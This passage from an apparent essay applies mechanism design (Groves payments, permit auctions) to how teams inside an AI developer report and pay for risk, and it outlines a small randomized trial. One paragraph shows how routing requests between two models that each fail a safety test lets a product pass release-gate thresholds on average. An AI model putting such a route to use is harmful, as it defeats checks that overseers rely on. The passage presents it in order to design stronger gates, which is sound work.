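This uses the same principle as the pivot payment, so honesty is a dominant strategy. If three identical teams share the demand in the example, each buys 2 permits at 6 and gets back 10% of the 12 it paid. With ten teams the refund is 2.6%, and with a hundred it is under 0.3%, so the scheme comes close to charging a single price. After refunds, the three teams pay 32.4 in total for a harm of 18. Montero shows that the developer can return much of this money without affecting the bids, though it can't always return exactly the right amount.

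The auction also handles collusion well. Colluding teams do best when one of them submits an honest bid for the whole group and the others bid nothing. They then pay 18 instead of 32.4, but the developer still issues 6 permits, which the teams can divide among themselves.

The auction also works with a fixed risk limit. If the developer allows only 6 units regardless of demand, the auction gives them to the teams that value them most. Montero notes that Dasgupta and colleagues' tax can fail in this case, because all firms might report having no costs and take equal shares.

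Montero assumes that the regulator can accurately measure each firm's pollution and that permits come in small units. A developer might meet both conditions for unmonitored use, but a yes-or-no monitor that needs work from all three teams can't be divided into permits.

In a small company, teams may know each other's costs better than the risk owner does. *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* (Duggan and Roberts, 2002) describes a scheme that uses this kind of knowledge. Each firm chooses how much pollution to buy and states how much its neighbour will buy. The neighbour's price depends on that statement, and the firm pays a penalty if the statement is wrong. A firm therefore can't influence its own price. The only equilibrium in the model is efficient, but every firm has to know every other firm's costs. With at least three firms, an extended version also prevents any two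 from both gaining by cheating together.

### Proposals to use mechanism design for AI risk

Of the published proposals, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Mechanism Design for Truthful Risk Reporting* seems closest to using Groves payments inside an AI developer. The developer would set a risk budget, teams would report how much of it they need, and each team would pay for the risk it imposes on others. The proposal includes the standard Vickrey-Clarke-Groves formula but no worked example for AI and no test.

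The proposal's main weakness is that it mixes up two kinds of private information. The payments could reveal how much a larger risk budget is worth to a team, as Montero's auction does, but not how risky the team's work is, which is the problem the proposal starts from. If a product uses 6 units of the risk budget and its team reports 2, the team pays for 2. Jehiel and Moldovanu's results imply that no formula based only on reports will fix this, so the developer needs a separate measure of the risk. The proposal's other suggestions, such as independent red teams (testers who attack a system to find its flaws) with the power to block a release, don't depend on the formula and are more convincing.

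Two other works apply similar theory to AI companies from the outside. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a regulator that can test a company's model but can't see how it works. The company pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it can earn. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out every bad model while admitting every good one only if every random mixture of bad models also counts as bad.

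This result could affect release gates. Suppose a model has to score at least 40 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 100 and 0, and another scores 0 and 100. Both fail, but a product that sends half its requests to each model averages 50 on each test and passes. The risk owner can prevent this by testing each model separately. If it can test only the product as a whole, it needs a stricter rule, which may also reject some safe products.

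Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit. A pre-training team whose work makes safety easier for product teams is in a similar position. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks and doesn't deal with teams inside a developer.

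### A small trial

A developer could test Groves payments cheaply on minor measures beyond what its safety framework requires, so that a mistake can't take it over its risk limit. For example, three teams could decide each week whether to scan an extra sample of their internal model use. If the decision turns out badly, they can reverse it the following week. The trial could work like this:

1. **Fix the benefit first.** A unit with no stake in the decision sets H at, say, $10,000 for each scan before anyone reports a cost.
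2. **Compare methods at random.** In some weeks, chosen by lot, the teams get Groves subsidies. In the others, the risk owner simply asks for their costs and adds them up. The risk owner also writes down each week what it would have ordered without any reports.
3. **Check delivery.** Another unit keeps the logs that show whether the scans ran.
4. **Cap the budget.** If the rules don't allow negative reports, three teams can't receive more than $30,000 for one scan, even if they all report zero. The developer should limit the number of scans instead of cutting payments afterwards, because teams that expect cuts have a reason to change their reports.
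5. **Audit the costs.** Auditors work out what each scan would really have cost, whether or not it went ahead. The results don't affect payments, and the people who set the teams' budgets never see them.
6. **Use outside incident data.** The developer counts problems that users, other companies or another unit's logs reveal, not those that the three teams report themselves.

The developer should state the test of success before starting. One reasonable test is whether Groves payments produce a larger net benefit than both plain requests and the risk owner's own guesses, after subtracting staff time and any other real costs of running them. The test should also require that incidents from outside sources not rise, though there are so few incidents that this would catch only a serious problem.

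The trial has to be long enough to show a difference. If plain requests lead to the wrong decision 30% of the time and Groves payments 10% of the time, the developer would need about 60 decisions under each method for a good chance of detecting that difference. Six groups of three teams could make that many in about five months, for at most $1.8 million in subsidies. The trial would take longer if each group tended to repeat the same mistakes.

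The trial should use measures that cause little delay, because delay is hard to audit. With so little money at stake, teams may not bother to lie or to learn the rule. If the first round succeeds, the developer could repeat it with an H of $100,000 and see whether teams still report honestly. The developer should stop the trial if all three teams' reports fall below their audited costs at the same time, which would suggest collusion, or if teams start neglecting safety work that earns no payment.
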